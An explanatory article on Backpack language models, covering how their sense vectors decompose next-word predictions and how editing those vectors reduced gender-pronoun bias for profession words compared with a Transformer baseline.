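# Editing sense vectors in Backpack language models to reduce gender bias and steer topics

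## How a Backpack model predicts the next word

A Backpack is a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. For every word in its vocabulary, it stores several fixed lists of numbers called sense vectors. It predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far, so a person can separate the prediction into contributions from each of those words. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues at Stanford University, 2023) introduced the design and showed that editing the sense vectors changes what the model writes. One edit weakened the model's tendency to follow "nurse" with "she" and "CEO" with "he", and another steered its text towards a chosen topic, such as sports.

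*Backpack Language Models* illustrates the motive for the design with the unfinished sentence "The CEO believes that". A model trained on web text tends to favour "he" over "she" as the next word. The word "CEO" is responsible, because replacing it with "nurse" reverses the preference. The obvious repair would be to change something about the word "CEO" once and have the change hold in every sentence that contains it. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, there is no obvious place to make that change, because the effect of "CEO" on the prediction depends on all the other words through many layers of nonlinear computation. A Backpack has such a place, and how far an edit there reaches depends on the model's arithmetic, which is fairly simple.

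### Tokens, logits and the matrix E

Language models work on tokens, which are common words, pieces of less common words, and punctuation. The 2023 Backpack models use the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, a Transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, a Backpack computes a score, called a logit, for each of these tokens as the possible next one.

A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as probable.

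The logits come from a single vector, o, which summarizes what the model has computed about the text so far. In the best-known Backpack, o has 768 numbers. The embedding matrix E has one column of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of o with that token's column, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The logits for the whole vocabulary are Eᵀo.

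So far this describes an ordinary Transformer just as well. The two architectures part ways over where o comes from.

### The weighted sum

Each token x in a Backpack's vocabulary has k sense vectors (usually 16), C(x)₁ to C(x)ₖ, each with the same dimension as o. These vectors are the same in every text, so "science" has the same 16 sense vectors in a physics lecture as in a film review.

What varies is how much each of them counts. A Transformer processes the text so far and produces a state for every position. Then, for each sense number ℓ from 1 to k, the model compares the state at the current position i with the state at every position j up to and including i, and a softmax turns the comparisons into sense weights, written αₗᵢⱼ. The weight αₗᵢⱼ is the amount of sense ℓ of the token at position j that goes into the prediction made at position i. With the weights in hand, the model adds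 up:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

probabilities of the next token = softmax(Eᵀoᵢ)

In words: go through every token in the text so far, take each of its k sense vectors, multiply it by its weight, and add all the results together. After a hundred tokens the sum has 1,600 terms. (The indexing in the 2023 paper is a little loose about which position predicts which token. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, write it cleanly: the vector at one position predicts the token at the next.)

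Multiplying a sum by Eᵀ gives the same answer as multiplying each term and then adding, so the logits split up in the same way:

logitsᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ EᵀC(xⱼ)ₗ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one sense vector of "science", multiplied by Eᵀ, gives 8 for the token "settled". In a text where that sense has a weight of 0.25, it adds 2 to the logit of "settled". In a text where the weight is 0.01, it adds 0.08. Because the 8 is the same in both texts, a person can calculate the direct effect of an edit in advance.

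The model therefore accounts for context only through the weights α. The Transformer inside a Backpack can be as complex as any other, but it outputs only these weights, so it cannot add anything to o that isn't already in the sense vectors of the words in the text.

For each sense number, the weights sum to one across the positions of the text. When the text has only one token, every weight is therefore 1, and the prediction comes from the unweighted sum of that token's sixteen sense vectors. With more tokens, giving less weight to sense 3 of one word means giving more to sense 3 of another. The weights in the 2023 design also cannot be negative, a restriction that a 2026 redesign removes.

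Hewitt and colleagues report often hearing the concern that a sum of fixed word vectors can't handle something like negation. They reply that a network that detects the "not" can adjust the weights accordingly, as long as the words in the text supply the sense vectors needed for the right prediction. They add that if the vocabulary has at least as many linearly independent sense vectors as o has entries, a sufficiently complex weighting network could combine them to build any o it needed. This second argument is looser than it sounds, because the network can use only the sense vectors of words in the text, and its weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers.

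### Why a Transformer lacks this form

Some older and simpler models are also Backpacks. The "continuous bag-of-words" version of word2vec, from 2013, predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the words around it. This makes it a Backpack with one sense per word and equal weights. The name "Backpack" refers to the bag of words, because a backpack is a bag with more order in it. A single layer of self-attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a Transformer, is a Backpack too.

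A full Transformer stacks many such layers and puts a nonlinear feed-forward network after each one. From the second layer on, the vectors being added up depend on the whole text rather than on single words, so there is no fixed list of vectors for "science" to look up or edit. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) computed the fixed per-word vectors implied by a trained Transformer's attention layers and tried to rebuild the model's output from those alone. The relative error was 0.85, and they conclude that "most of a Transformer is genuinely outside Backpack form".

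### Reading a sense vector

To find out what a sense vector does, multiply it by Eᵀ. The result is its projection, a list of 50,257 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. Up to the sense weight, these are exactly the amounts that the sense adds to the logits in any text whatever. Sorting the list shows which next tokens the sense favours most. For the word "science", Hewitt and colleagues print the top of the list for five of the sixteen senses:

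| Sense of "science" | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| 3 | fiction, fictional, Fiction, literacy, denial |
| 7 | replication, citation, Hubble, reprodu, Discovery |
| 8 | clones, experiments, mage, experiment, rats |
| 9 | religion, rology, hydra, religions, nec |
| 10 | settled, sett, settle, unsett, Sett |

Sense 3 of "science" promotes words that complete common phrases, such as "fiction", "literacy" and "denial". Sense 10 promotes words that fit disputes over whether the science is settled, and sense 8 promotes words related to the laboratory. Sense 9 is harder to interpret. "Religion" is naturally associated with "science", but the connection to "hydra" and "nec" is unclear.

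These vectors separate the different ways in which having seen "science" helps to predict what follows. Hewitt and colleagues call this predictive utility and say that it doesn't line up with traditional word senses. A dictionary would separate science as a body of knowledge from a science as one branch of study, and none of these vectors is a sense of that kind. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (Cruz, Adelani and Aji, 2026), which adapted an English Backpack to four other languages, also warns that the senses are continuous representations and "not discrete, interpretable categories".

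Nobody labels the senses. Training adjusts the whole model to predict the next token better, and the sixteen vectors take on different roles as a result. A given sense often plays a similar role for different words. Sense 3 tends to favour the token that comes immediately next, so "pizza" gives "cutter" and "maker", and "interest" gives "rate". For many proper names, sense 7 collects associations ("Apple" gives "macOS", "iCloud" and "Siri"). Sense 12 holds close relatives of almost any word, such as "quick" and "quicker" for "quickly". These similarities probably arise because the model computes all sixteen vectors from the token's column in E, using a single feed-forward network shared by the whole vocabulary, instead of storing each vector separately. Some senses are less consistent, though. Sense 10 of "science" is about things being settled, while sense 10 of "nurse" carries pronouns.

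A list of five tokens also shows only five of the 50,257 scores in a projection, all of which count in the sum. A person who labels the projection from its top few scores is therefore guessing, even though the scores themselves are exact.

Comparisons with human ratings of word similarity give better evidence than such lists that the vectors carry word meaning. Hewitt and colleagues measured how well the closeness of two words' sense vectors tracks those ratings. On SimLex-999, a standard set of rated word pairs, sense 12 reached a rank correlation of 0.522, against 0.492 for the word embeddings of GPT-J, a Transformer with 6 billion parameters. On a set made up only of verbs, sense 14 reached 0.502 and GPT-J 0.374. GPT-J scored slightly higher on one older and much smaller set (0.766 against 0.754 for sense 12). So individual senses do specialise in ways that agree with human judgement,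 but these results don't show that each of the sixteen has a meaning one could name.

### The released model

Most of the work on editing Backpacks starts from Backpack-GPT2 or copies its design. The model has 170 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About 124 million are in the Transformer that computes the weights, which is the same size as the smallest GPT-2, and 46 million are in the network that produces the sense vectors. Each of the 50,257 tokens has 16 sense vectors, for a total of 804,112. Storing them all as separate parameters would take about 618 million numbers, several times the size of the entire model, so the shared network computes them instead. The sense vectors don't change after training, so they can be stored in a lookup table.

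Hewitt and colleagues trained the model on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. Training took 100,000 steps and covered about 52 billion tokens, or roughly five passes through the data. Stanford NLP's *Model Card for Backpack-GPT2* lists the training time as about four days on four A100 graphics processors, and describes the model as suitable for research but not for production. The model is small and English-only, and the 2023 results at this size come from a single training run. When Skianis and colleagues ran the released model again three years later, the sum over senses reproduced its logits to within a relative error of 4 in 10 million, which confirms that the equations above describe the released model.

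### What the design costs

Perplexity is the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text held back from training, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Giving each word several senses lowers perplexity substantially. In shorter training runs with a smaller model, Hewitt and colleagues got a perplexity of 38.6 with one sense per token, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with sixteen and 24.1 with sixty-four. Going from one sense to four added only 1.3 million parameters to a model of 74 million, so extra size can't account for much of the drop from 38.6 to 29.3.

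The main comparison set each Backpack against a Transformer identical to the one inside it. The 170-million-parameter Backpack and the 124-million-parameter Transformer effectively tied on OpenWebText, with perplexities of 20.1 and 20.2. The Backpack was better at predicting the last word of long passages (37.5% correct against 34.9%) and worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (76.3% against 81.9%). It also used 46 million more parameters and took about 1.4 times as long to run. The Backpack's perplexity lead over its inner Transformer shrank from 2.9 points at the smallest model size to 1.0 at the middle size and 0.1 at the largest. This trend is unfavorable, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single run at each size.

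Skianis and colleagues compared Backpacks and Transformers with the same number of parameters. At 70 million parameters, trained on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103, the Backpack had a perplexity of 24.60 and the Transformer 21.09. At 350 million, trained on OpenWebText, the Backpack had 20.48 and the Transformer 18.02. The two sizes were trained on different texts, so the smaller gap at 350 million doesn't show that the gap closes with scale. The Backpack trained slightly slower, by 7% at the smaller size and 4% at the larger.

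Most of the gap seems to come from the Backpack having fewer layers. Sense vectors take up parameters that could otherwise go to Transformer layers, so at 70 million parameters the Backpack had 8 layers where the plain Transformer had 14. An 8-layer Transformer with no sense vectors scored 23.38, so losing six layers accounts for 2.29 of the 3.51 points. Adding a nonlinear network after the weighted sum, which makes the decomposition of the logits no longer exact, lowered the Backpack's score only from 24.60 to 23.97, so the linear form accounts for a fairly small part of the gap.

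The two papers' results differ. In 2023 the Backpacks matched or beat Transformers of the same depth, but in 2026 the 70-million-parameter Backpack trailed its 8-layer counterpart by 1.22 points despite having 19 million more parameters. Shorter training may be one reason. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that Backpacks take longer to converge, and the 2026 runs at this size covered about 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion in the 2023 runs. Nobody has tested that explanation or published a comparison at a larger scale. Stanford CRFM released a Backpack with 1.4 billion parameters, but its *Model Card for Levanter-Backpack-1.4B* gives a loss curve without a Transformer for comparison.

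For now, a Backpack that predicts well has to be trained as one from the start, because converting a trained Transformer into a Backpack has made its predictions much worse. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried three ways of converting SmolLM2-360M, an open English model with a perplexity of 25.1. The converted models had perplexities of 196, 237 and 357, and their recall of facts fell to well under half of the original's. Damage to the old weights can't be the explanation, since the method that scored 237 left the original network untouched and trained only the new sense parts. Cruz and Aji instead attribute the loss to the many directions in which the Transformer's final states vary. The 32 most important directions, matching the 32 senses of the converted models, capture 84.9% of the variance, and reaching 95% takes 287. They note that this doesn't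 prove conversion is impossible, since the sense vectors in the sum change with the text and could in principle cover more directions. Still, Backpacks trained from scratch trail Transformers of equal size by a few points, while the converted models had roughly 8 to 14 times the perplexity of the original.

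## What changing a sense vector alters and what it leaves alone

A Backpack predicts somewhat worse than a Transformer of equal size, but it allows edits whose direct effect a person can calculate. Hewitt and colleagues claimed in 2023 that such edits "apply identically (up to a non-negative scalar weight) regardless of context". This follows from the model's arithmetic, but it applies only to a single prediction made from a fixed text, and an edit can still miss its target or have unwanted effects in several ways.

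### The effect of scaling one sense

Take a word x, say "nurse", and multiply its sense vector number ℓ by some number s. Setting s to 0.5 halves the sense, and setting it to 0 removes it. In the sum that produces the logits, the only terms that change are those for sense ℓ at the positions where x occurs. Write A for the total sense weight at those positions, and E(a) for the column of the embedding matrix that belongs to token a. Before the edit, these terms together contributed A · C(x)ₗ·E(a) to the logit of a. Afterwards they contribute s times as much, so

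change in the logit of a = (s − 1) · A · C(x)ₗ·E(a)

A comparison of two tokens, such as "she" and "he", is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits. Therefore

change in the log-odds of a against b = (s − 1) · A · C(x)ₗ·(E(a) − E(b))

The editor chooses s, and the last factor is a fixed number that anyone with the model can look up, so only A depends on the text. In the 2023 design, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so A lies between 0 and 1. Context can therefore shrink the effect of an edit, even to zero, but it can't reverse the effect or push it beyond the full projection. Context also can't change the ratio between an edit's effects on different words. If removing a sense lowers the logit of "she" twice as much as that of "her" in one text, it does so in every text where the sense has any weight.

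The effect on probabilities is less uniform because it depends on the starting probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% probability to 73%, but raises a 99% probability only to 99.6%.

The same reasoning covers edits that change a vector's direction. Adding a vector d to the sense changes the logit of token a by A · d·E(a). Hewitt and colleagues tried this kind of edit on the word "MacBook". They removed the component along "Apple" from each of its sense vectors and added a proportional amount of "HP", so senses that had little to do with "Apple" hardly changed. The edited model then generated text describing the MacBook as if it were an HP computer. Hewitt and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, with sample texts but no measurements.

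### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sense of "nurse" has a projection of +12 on "she" and −11 on "he", a difference of 23, and that everything else in the text makes neither pronoun more likely. At a sense weight of 0.05, the sense adds 0.05 × 23 = 1.15 to the log-odds of "she" against "he", which makes "she" about e^1.15 ≈ 3.2 times as likely as "he". At a weight of 0.15, it adds 3.45, which makes "she" about 32 times as likely.

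| Sense weight | Odds of "she" to "he" before the edit | After halving the sense | After removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 32 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Halving the sense halves the log-odds, so the new odds are the square root of the original odds. The same edit leaves a slight preference for "she" in the text in one row and a fairly strong one in the other.

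Removal gives even odds in both rows only because the example assumes everything else is balanced. If the other words instead favour "he" by 0.5 in log-odds, or about 1.6 to 1, removing the nurse sense leaves "he" ahead by that amount in both texts. Exact balance would require multiplying the sense by about 0.43 in the text where its weight is 0.05, and by about 0.14 where its weight is 0.15. No single value of s balances both, so a fixed edit to a word can reduce its bias on average but can't be expected to equalise the pronouns in every sentence.

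### Why the edit does not disturb the sense weights

Multiplying a sense vector by s has the same effect as multiplying its weight by s, because α · (sC) = (sα) · C. An editor can therefore store the scaled vector or multiply the weights while the model runs. The two are equivalent only if the editor multiplies the weights after the softmax that produces them and doesn't rescale them to sum to one. Rescaling would move the weight taken from "nurse" to the same-numbered sense of other words. Editing the weights is also more flexible because the multiplier can vary by position, while a changed vector applies wherever the word occurs.

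The derivation also assumes that the edit does not change A. This is true because the Transformer that produces the sense weights and the network that produces the sense vectors both start from the words' embeddings, and their outputs are combined only in the final sum, so changing a stored sense vector does not affect the weights.

An edited Backpack and the original give their sense vectors the same weights for a given text. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this to save computation in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*. They run both Backpacks and add the difference between their predictions to those of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter Transformer. They need to calculate the weights, which take most of the Backpacks' computation, only once, so the second Backpack adds little more than a second final sum. If a text contains none of the edited tokens, the difference is zero and GPT-J's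 prediction doesn't change.

The embedding matrix E is a much worse place to intervene than the sense vectors, because the model uses it as input to the Transformer, as input to the network that generates the senses, and to score the next token. Changing the column for "nurse" would alter all sixteen of the word's sense vectors and the sense weights in texts containing it. It would also alter the logit of "nurse" as the next token in every text, even those where the word hasn't appeared.

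All words in the vocabulary share the network that generates the sense vectors, so changing that network to edit one word would also alter the vectors of other words, though not the sense weights. When Hewitt and colleagues trained edits in 2024, they kept all other vectors unchanged by storing the changes separately for each chosen vector, which added a small number of parameters to the model.

### Two conditions on the claim

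Nothing nonlinear may come between the weighted sum and the logits. Many networks normalise a vector before using it, rescaling it according to its own size. If a Backpack did this to the sum, removing one sense would change the scale of all the others, and the effect of the edit would depend on everything else in the text. For this reason, Skianis and colleagues leave out any such step after the sum.

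They also tested how well the calculated contributions predict the effect of removing a term from the sum. Each term is one sense of one word in the text. At 300 positions in held-out text, they removed, one at a time, the ten terms that contributed most to the logit of the correct next token, and compared the change in the logit with the calculated contribution. In both the original design and their own, the change matched the calculated contribution to about one part in a million. In models with an extra nonlinear network after the sum, the calculated contribution was typically wrong by 43 to 48%.

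The close agreement mainly serves as a check on the code, since the algebra allows no other result. The size of the effects is more informative. Removing all ten terms at once from a softmax Backpack, the original 2023 design, lowered the log-probability of the correct token by 3.49 on average, roughly a 33-fold fall in its probability. Removing ten random terms lowered it by only 0.01. With texts of up to 512 tokens and 16 senses per token, the sum can have more than 8,000 terms, so a prediction seems to depend heavily on a few of them. Editing one sense can therefore change a prediction substantially if its term is among those few.

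The claim also requires that sense weights are never negative. That was true of all Backpacks until 2026, when Skianis and colleagues introduced the differential Backpack. Each of its sense weights is the difference between two softmaxes, with the second multiplied by a learned number λ, so a weight can fall anywhere between −λ and 1. This is meant to let the model subtract a sense that doesn't fit the context, as well as ignore it. In a financial text, the differential model gave the river sense of "bank" a weight of −0.50, whereas the softmax model gave its own river sense a weight of 0.06.

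In the differential model they examined, every sense had positive weights in some contexts and negative weights in others. Turning down a sense therefore doesn't always move a prediction in the same direction, and an editor can't tell the direction from the vector alone. If the invented nurse sense had a weight of −0.05, it would make "he" 3.2 times as likely as "she", and removing it would make "she" more likely. The direct effect can still be calculated exactly once the weights for a text are known, but the 2023 claim applies to this model only if "non-negative" is removed from it.

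### Where the word is absent, and where it is present

If a fixed text doesn't contain the edited token, the edit changes no term of the sum and therefore no logit. This is guaranteed without testing. Fine-tuning a Transformer offers no comparable guarantee, because it usually changes parameters that the model uses for every text.

Editing a token's sense vector is guaranteed to leave the model's predictions unchanged only in texts without that token. Where "nurse" does occur, the edit can change the logit of every token in the vocabulary, because the sense vector contributes to all of them. A sense labelled "gender" can also have other effects. For example, the one that Hewitt and colleagues scale down for "nurse" also strongly raises the score of "professional".

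The edit changes even the probability of a token whose projection is exactly zero, because probabilities have to add up to one. In the invented nurse example, the sense has a weight of 0.15. If it has no effect on the logit of "they", and "she", "he" and "they" are the only possible next words and would be equally likely without the sense, then "she" has a probability of 84%, "they" 14% and "he" 3% before the edit. Removing the sense gives each word 33%, so the probability of "they" more than doubles although its logit doesn't change. In the 2023 experiments, the edit slightly raised the probability of "they" relative to "he" or "she".

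A narrower edit, such as removing only the part of the vector that separates "she" from "he", can reduce these effects but not eliminate them. Keeping the relative probabilities of the other 50,255 tokens unchanged would impose a separate condition for nearly every one of them, and the vector has only 768 numbers to adjust. Unless the embedding matrix is very unusual, any change to a sense vector that affects the two pronouns will also change the relative probabilities of other tokens. The size of those changes has to be measured.

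### Texts that already state a gender

An editor who wants "nurse" to stop suggesting "she" probably wants this only when the text leaves the nurse's gender open. But the edit applies equally to "The nurse said that" and to a text that has already indicated the nurse's gender, for example by mentioning "her steady hands".

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the earlier pronoun and the other words favour "she" by 3 in log-odds, or 20 to 1. The nurse sense, at a weight of 0.05, raises the odds to 63 to 1. Removing it brings them back to 20 to 1, so the model is a little less sure of the correct pronoun. If the text had said "his" and favoured "he" by the same amount, the nurse sense would have lowered the odds of "he" to 6.4 to 1. Removing it would restore them to 20 to 1, making the model more sure of the correct pronoun.

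Removing a sense only takes away its influence on the model's predictions. An edit that adds influence in the opposite direction is riskier. One of the 2024 edits changed the sense vectors of "sheriff" to favour words like "her", which works against the correct pronoun whenever the sheriff in the text is a man. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the model can still copy a pronoun that appears earlier in the text. This is possible because the earlier pronoun has its own sense vectors, which the edit doesn't change. The copying isn't guaranteed to outweigh the edit, but in their tests the trained edits caused no measurable loss on texts of this kind.

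### Other forms and other uses of the word

Each token has its own sense vectors, so "nurse", the capitalised "Nurse" and the plural "nurses" don't share them. GPT-2's vocabulary even has different tokens for the same word with and without a space before it. Editing one form doesn't change the others, so an editor has to find and edit them all. The 2024 tests don't measure how much bias remains in unedited forms, because Hewitt and colleagues told the language model that paraphrased their test sentences to keep the profession's token exactly the same.

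An edit can also affect words it was not meant to change, because the tokenizer splits some words into pieces that other words share. To teach the Backpack that the capital of Nauru is Yaren, the 2024 method changed sense vectors of the piece "aur". The model also uses those vectors for any other word that the tokenizer splits into pieces including "aur". Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2023 that short pieces of words are hard to interpret, and that this might make Backpacks harder to control in languages with richer word forms than English.

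A single token can also have several uses. The professions in the 2023 experiments include "cook" and "guard", which are also common verbs. Editing the noun "cook" also edits the verb, including where it appears in recipes. The damage may be small, because the model may give the gender sense little weight in a recipe, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

### Bias that the edit doesn't reach

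Removing one sense of "nurse" leaves the other fifteen in place, and any of them may also favour "she" over "he". The senses of other words in the sentence, such as "hospital", may do the same.

The sense weights are a less obvious source of bias. When "nurse" appears in a text, the Transformer that computes these weights can give more weight to senses of the surrounding words that favour "she". This bias doesn't appear in the sense vectors of "nurse", and editing those vectors doesn't remove it because the edit leaves the weights unchanged.

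The 2023 results show that some bias survives. Hewitt and colleagues measured how many times more likely the favoured pronoun was than the other, averaged over a set of prompts, so 1 would mean no bias. Removing the gender sense from the profession word lowered this figure from 4.34 to 2.88. That result alone doesn't show how much of the remaining bias comes from the word's other senses, from other words or from the weights. Some of it may also favour the pronoun that was less likely before the edit, because removing a sense can reverse the preference, as in the worked example, and the measure counts a preference in either direction.

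### Text that the model writes afterwards

The analysis so far assumes a fixed text. A model generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again from the longer text. If an edit changes "she" to "he" at one point, "he" and its sixteen sense vectors become part of the input for every later prediction, and the Transformer computes new sense weights from the altered text. The outputs with and without the edit can then diverge in ways that the formula for the direct effect doesn't cover, including in sentences that have nothing to do with nurses.

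Editing the sense vectors for "nurse" doesn't change the model's predictions while the word is absent from the text. But if the model generates the word, the edit applies from the next token onwards, even if the prompt didn't contain it.

Some of the change in a generated story is intended, since a story that calls a nurse "he" should keep using "he". But the usual measures can't detect whether the rest of the story changes in other ways. Perplexity scores the model on text it didn't write, and the KL divergence that Skianis and colleagues report for their gender edits compares only next-token predictions. The pronoun tests of 2023 and 2024 likewise measure only the probabilities of the next pronoun after a given text.

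## Turning down the gender sense of profession words

Hewitt and colleagues tested this kind of edit on job titles. While reading the sense vectors of their 170-million-parameter Backpack, they noticed that sense 10 of many profession words, including "nurse", "CEO" and "teacher", encoded the job's gender stereotype as pronouns. They turned sense 10 down and measured how much the model's preference between "he" and "she" shrank. A comparable edit to a Transformer was much less successful.

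### What sense 10 contains

Hewitt and colleagues list some of the tokens that sense 10 pushes up or down most strongly for two of the professions. Each token's score is the sense's projection onto that token.

| Sense 10 of "nurse" | Score | Sense 10 of "developer" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| professional | +12.21 | She | −15.27 |
| She | +11.62 | herself | −15.14 |
| himself | −13.38 | her | −13.02 |
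| His | −13.24 | corruption | −12.34 |
| his | −12.63 | she | −12.15 |
| his | −12.31 | gam | −12.14 |
| he | −11.39 | HR | −12.13 |

("His" in lower case appears twice, presumably once with a leading space and once without.)

For "nurse", the sense raises the score of "She" and lowers the scores of the masculine pronouns. For "developer", all the printed scores are negative, and the sense favours "he" mainly by making the feminine pronouns less likely, which is as effective as raising the score of "he".

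Some words in the lists are not about gender. The highest score printed for "nurse" belongs to "professional", and sense 10 of "developer" lowers the scores of "corruption", "HR" and the word fragment "gam" about as much as that of "she". The name "gender sense" therefore describes only the part of the vector that an editor cares about, and removing the vector also removes its other effects.

### Why the same sense number works for many professions

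The Backpack design does not assign gender to sense 10, and Hewitt and colleagues call the number incidental. For words other than professions, sense 10 can encode something quite different. Its top tokens for "quickly", for example, are "tering", "Bers" and "Fed", which have no obvious theme.

As with other senses, the agreement among professions probably comes from the shared network that generates the sense vectors. The network turns each word's embedding into 3,072 intermediate numbers and then into 12,288 outputs, which it splits into sixteen vectors of 768 numbers each. Sense 10 always comes from the same block of outputs, so if "nurse" and "receptionist" have similar embeddings, they will tend to have similar sense 10 vectors. If that block has learned to convert a job's gender associations into pronoun scores, it can do so for "developer" too, with the signs reversed.

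The sense weights may also contribute. The model computes the weights for sense 10 with one pair of matrices, which it uses for every word in every text. If those matrices tend to give a high weight to a noun for a person when a pronoun is likely to come next, training would tend to store pronoun information in sense 10 of all such nouns, where the model would use it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest in general terms that both the shared network and the weights help senses specialise, but they didn't test either explanation.

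When the same sense number carries gender across profession words, an editor can inspect a few words and apply the same edit to dozens, but this isn't guaranteed. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt found that sense 3 contributed most to gender bias in their Chinese model. Turning it down greatly reduced the bias of 警察 ("police") but didn't work for other words. They suspect that some of the gender information is spread over several senses. Their model also reads single characters, so a word like 警察 has two sets of sense vectors, which makes it harder to edit than an English word. Skianis and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating, separately for each profession, which sense most separates "he" from "she".

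### The test sentences and the score

The professions come from WinoBias, a 2018 collection of sentences for testing whether software that links pronouns to people relies on gender stereotypes. Hewitt and colleagues took 40 nouns from it, including "mechanic", "librarian", "sheriff", "hairdresser", "CEO" and "nurse". Another, "construction", was presumably shortened from "construction worker", and it produces test texts such as "My construction said that".

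They put each noun into 13 prompts (unfinished texts), which makes 520 combinations. Typical prompts are "My nurse believes that" and "The nurse was with the car. Then". Some are clumsy, such as "A nurse went to chat over to chat before". Each prompt contains one profession and no other clue to the person's gender, and its next word could be a pronoun.

For each text, the score takes the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word and divides the larger by the smaller. The result for the whole test is the average of these ratios:

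bias score = average of max( p(he)/p(she), p(she)/p(he) )

If "he" and "she" have probabilities of 30% and 10% in one text, and 5% and 20% in another, the ratios are 3 and 4, and the score is their average, 3.5. Taking the larger ratio each time prevents a preference for "he" after "CEO" from cancelling a preference for "she" after "nurse". A model that always gave the two pronouns equal probability would score 1.

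An average of ratios is sensitive to extreme cases. If nine texts have a ratio of 1.5 and a tenth has a ratio of 30, the average is 4.35. Hewitt and colleagues report only the average, so a fall in the score could mean that most professions became a little more balanced, or that a few very lopsided ones became much more balanced.

They first tried multiplying sense 10 of the profession word by zero, then tried removing only a fraction of it, chosen separately for each profession. They fitted these fractions on five prompts that were not among the 13 in the test, such as "The nurse came into the room. When". However, both sets used the same professions and similar prompts, including some that end in "When" or "Then" after a short sentence about the person. The test therefore shows that a fraction fitted to "nurse" carries over to other simple sentences about a nurse, but gives little evidence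 about longer or more natural text.

### Results

| Model and edit | Bias score | Reduction reported | Fall in the score itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | – | – |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% | 34% |
| Backpack, fitted fraction of sense 10 removed | 2.16 | 65% | 50% |
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | – | – |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 | 5% | 4% |
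| Transformer, fitted fraction of the direction removed | 7.02 | 0% | 0% |

The reported reductions are percentages of the score's excess over 1, the score of an unbiased model. The unedited Backpack's excess is 3.34. Removing sense 10 lowers the score by 1.46, or 44% of that excess, and the fitted fractions lower it by 2.18, or 65%. This is a reasonable way to count, since no edit can bring the score below 1. But the fitted fractions lower the score itself by half, so reading "65%" as a drop in the whole score overestimates the effect.

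A logarithmic scale is also natural, since changing a sense vector adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of the two pronouns. On that scale, the score moved 28% of the way to an unbiased 1 when Hewitt and colleagues removed sense 10, and 48% of the way when they used the fitted fractions. Both edits reduce bias on all of these scales, and the fitted version reduces it more, but the size of the reduction depends a good deal on the scale.

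Some bias remains after both edits. When one pronoun is 4.34 times as likely as the other, it gets 81% of their combined probability. At a ratio of 2.88 it gets 74%, and at 2.16 it gets 68%.

Removing a fitted fraction of sense 10 reduces bias more than removing all of it, which could be for either of two reasons. If the fractions lay between none and all of the sense, then in some texts the rest of the sum must favour the opposite pronoun, so removing sense 10 completely leaves a bias towards that pronoun. Alternatively, the fitting procedure may have been free to remove more than the whole sense, which would reverse it and let it offset bias from other sources. Hewitt and colleagues describe the edit as multiplication by a number below 1, which doesn't exclude negative numbers, and they don't print the fitted values. The difference matters to an editor because reversing a sense actively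 pushes the model towards the other pronoun.

The results come from one trained Backpack and one trained Transformer, without error bars. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 4.34 to 2.16, because the drop is large and the model's arithmetic gives a clear reason to expect one. The exact figures and the index of the sense to turn down could well differ in another training run.

### The Transformer comparison

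For the comparison, Hewitt and colleagues used their 124-million-parameter Transformer. They adapted a method that Bolukbasi and colleagues had published in 2016 for removing gender associations from word embeddings. The method takes the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she" as the direction of gender, and subtracts from the embedding of "nurse" whatever lies along that direction:

g = E(he) − E(she)

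new E(nurse) = E(nurse) − f · [ E(nurse)·g / g·g ] · g

Setting f = 1, which removes everything along g, lowered the score from 7.02 to 6.72. Fitting f separately for each profession left the score at 7.02, the same as with no edit. Fitting could have produced f = 1 for every word, so its failure to improve the score suggests that the edit's small effect varied from prompt to prompt.

The method suited the word embeddings of 2016 because people used those vectors directly, for example by taking dot products to see which words were related. Removing the component of "nurse" along g makes its dot products with "he" and "she" exactly equal, so no further correction is needed.

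In a Transformer, the embedding of "nurse" is only the input to the first of twelve layers. The logits of "he" and "she" come from the state after the last layer, so equal dot products at the input don't imply equal logits. The edit also removes only one of 768 directions. The altered vector is still easy to recognise as "nurse", so the later layers can presumably still associate the word with "she" much as before. Hewitt and colleagues didn't check this explanation, but it fits the tiny change in the score.

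The comparison is a reasonably fair test of whether editing a word's stored vector works as well in a Transformer as in a Backpack. Both edits change one stored vector of the word, once, for all contexts, and both have at most one adjustable number per profession. However, adjusting all 768 numbers of the Transformer's embedding might have worked better than moving it along one preselected direction. The comparison is much weaker evidence that Transformers are hard to debias, because the Transformer edit is made at the point furthest from the prediction, while the Backpack edit acts directly on the final sum.

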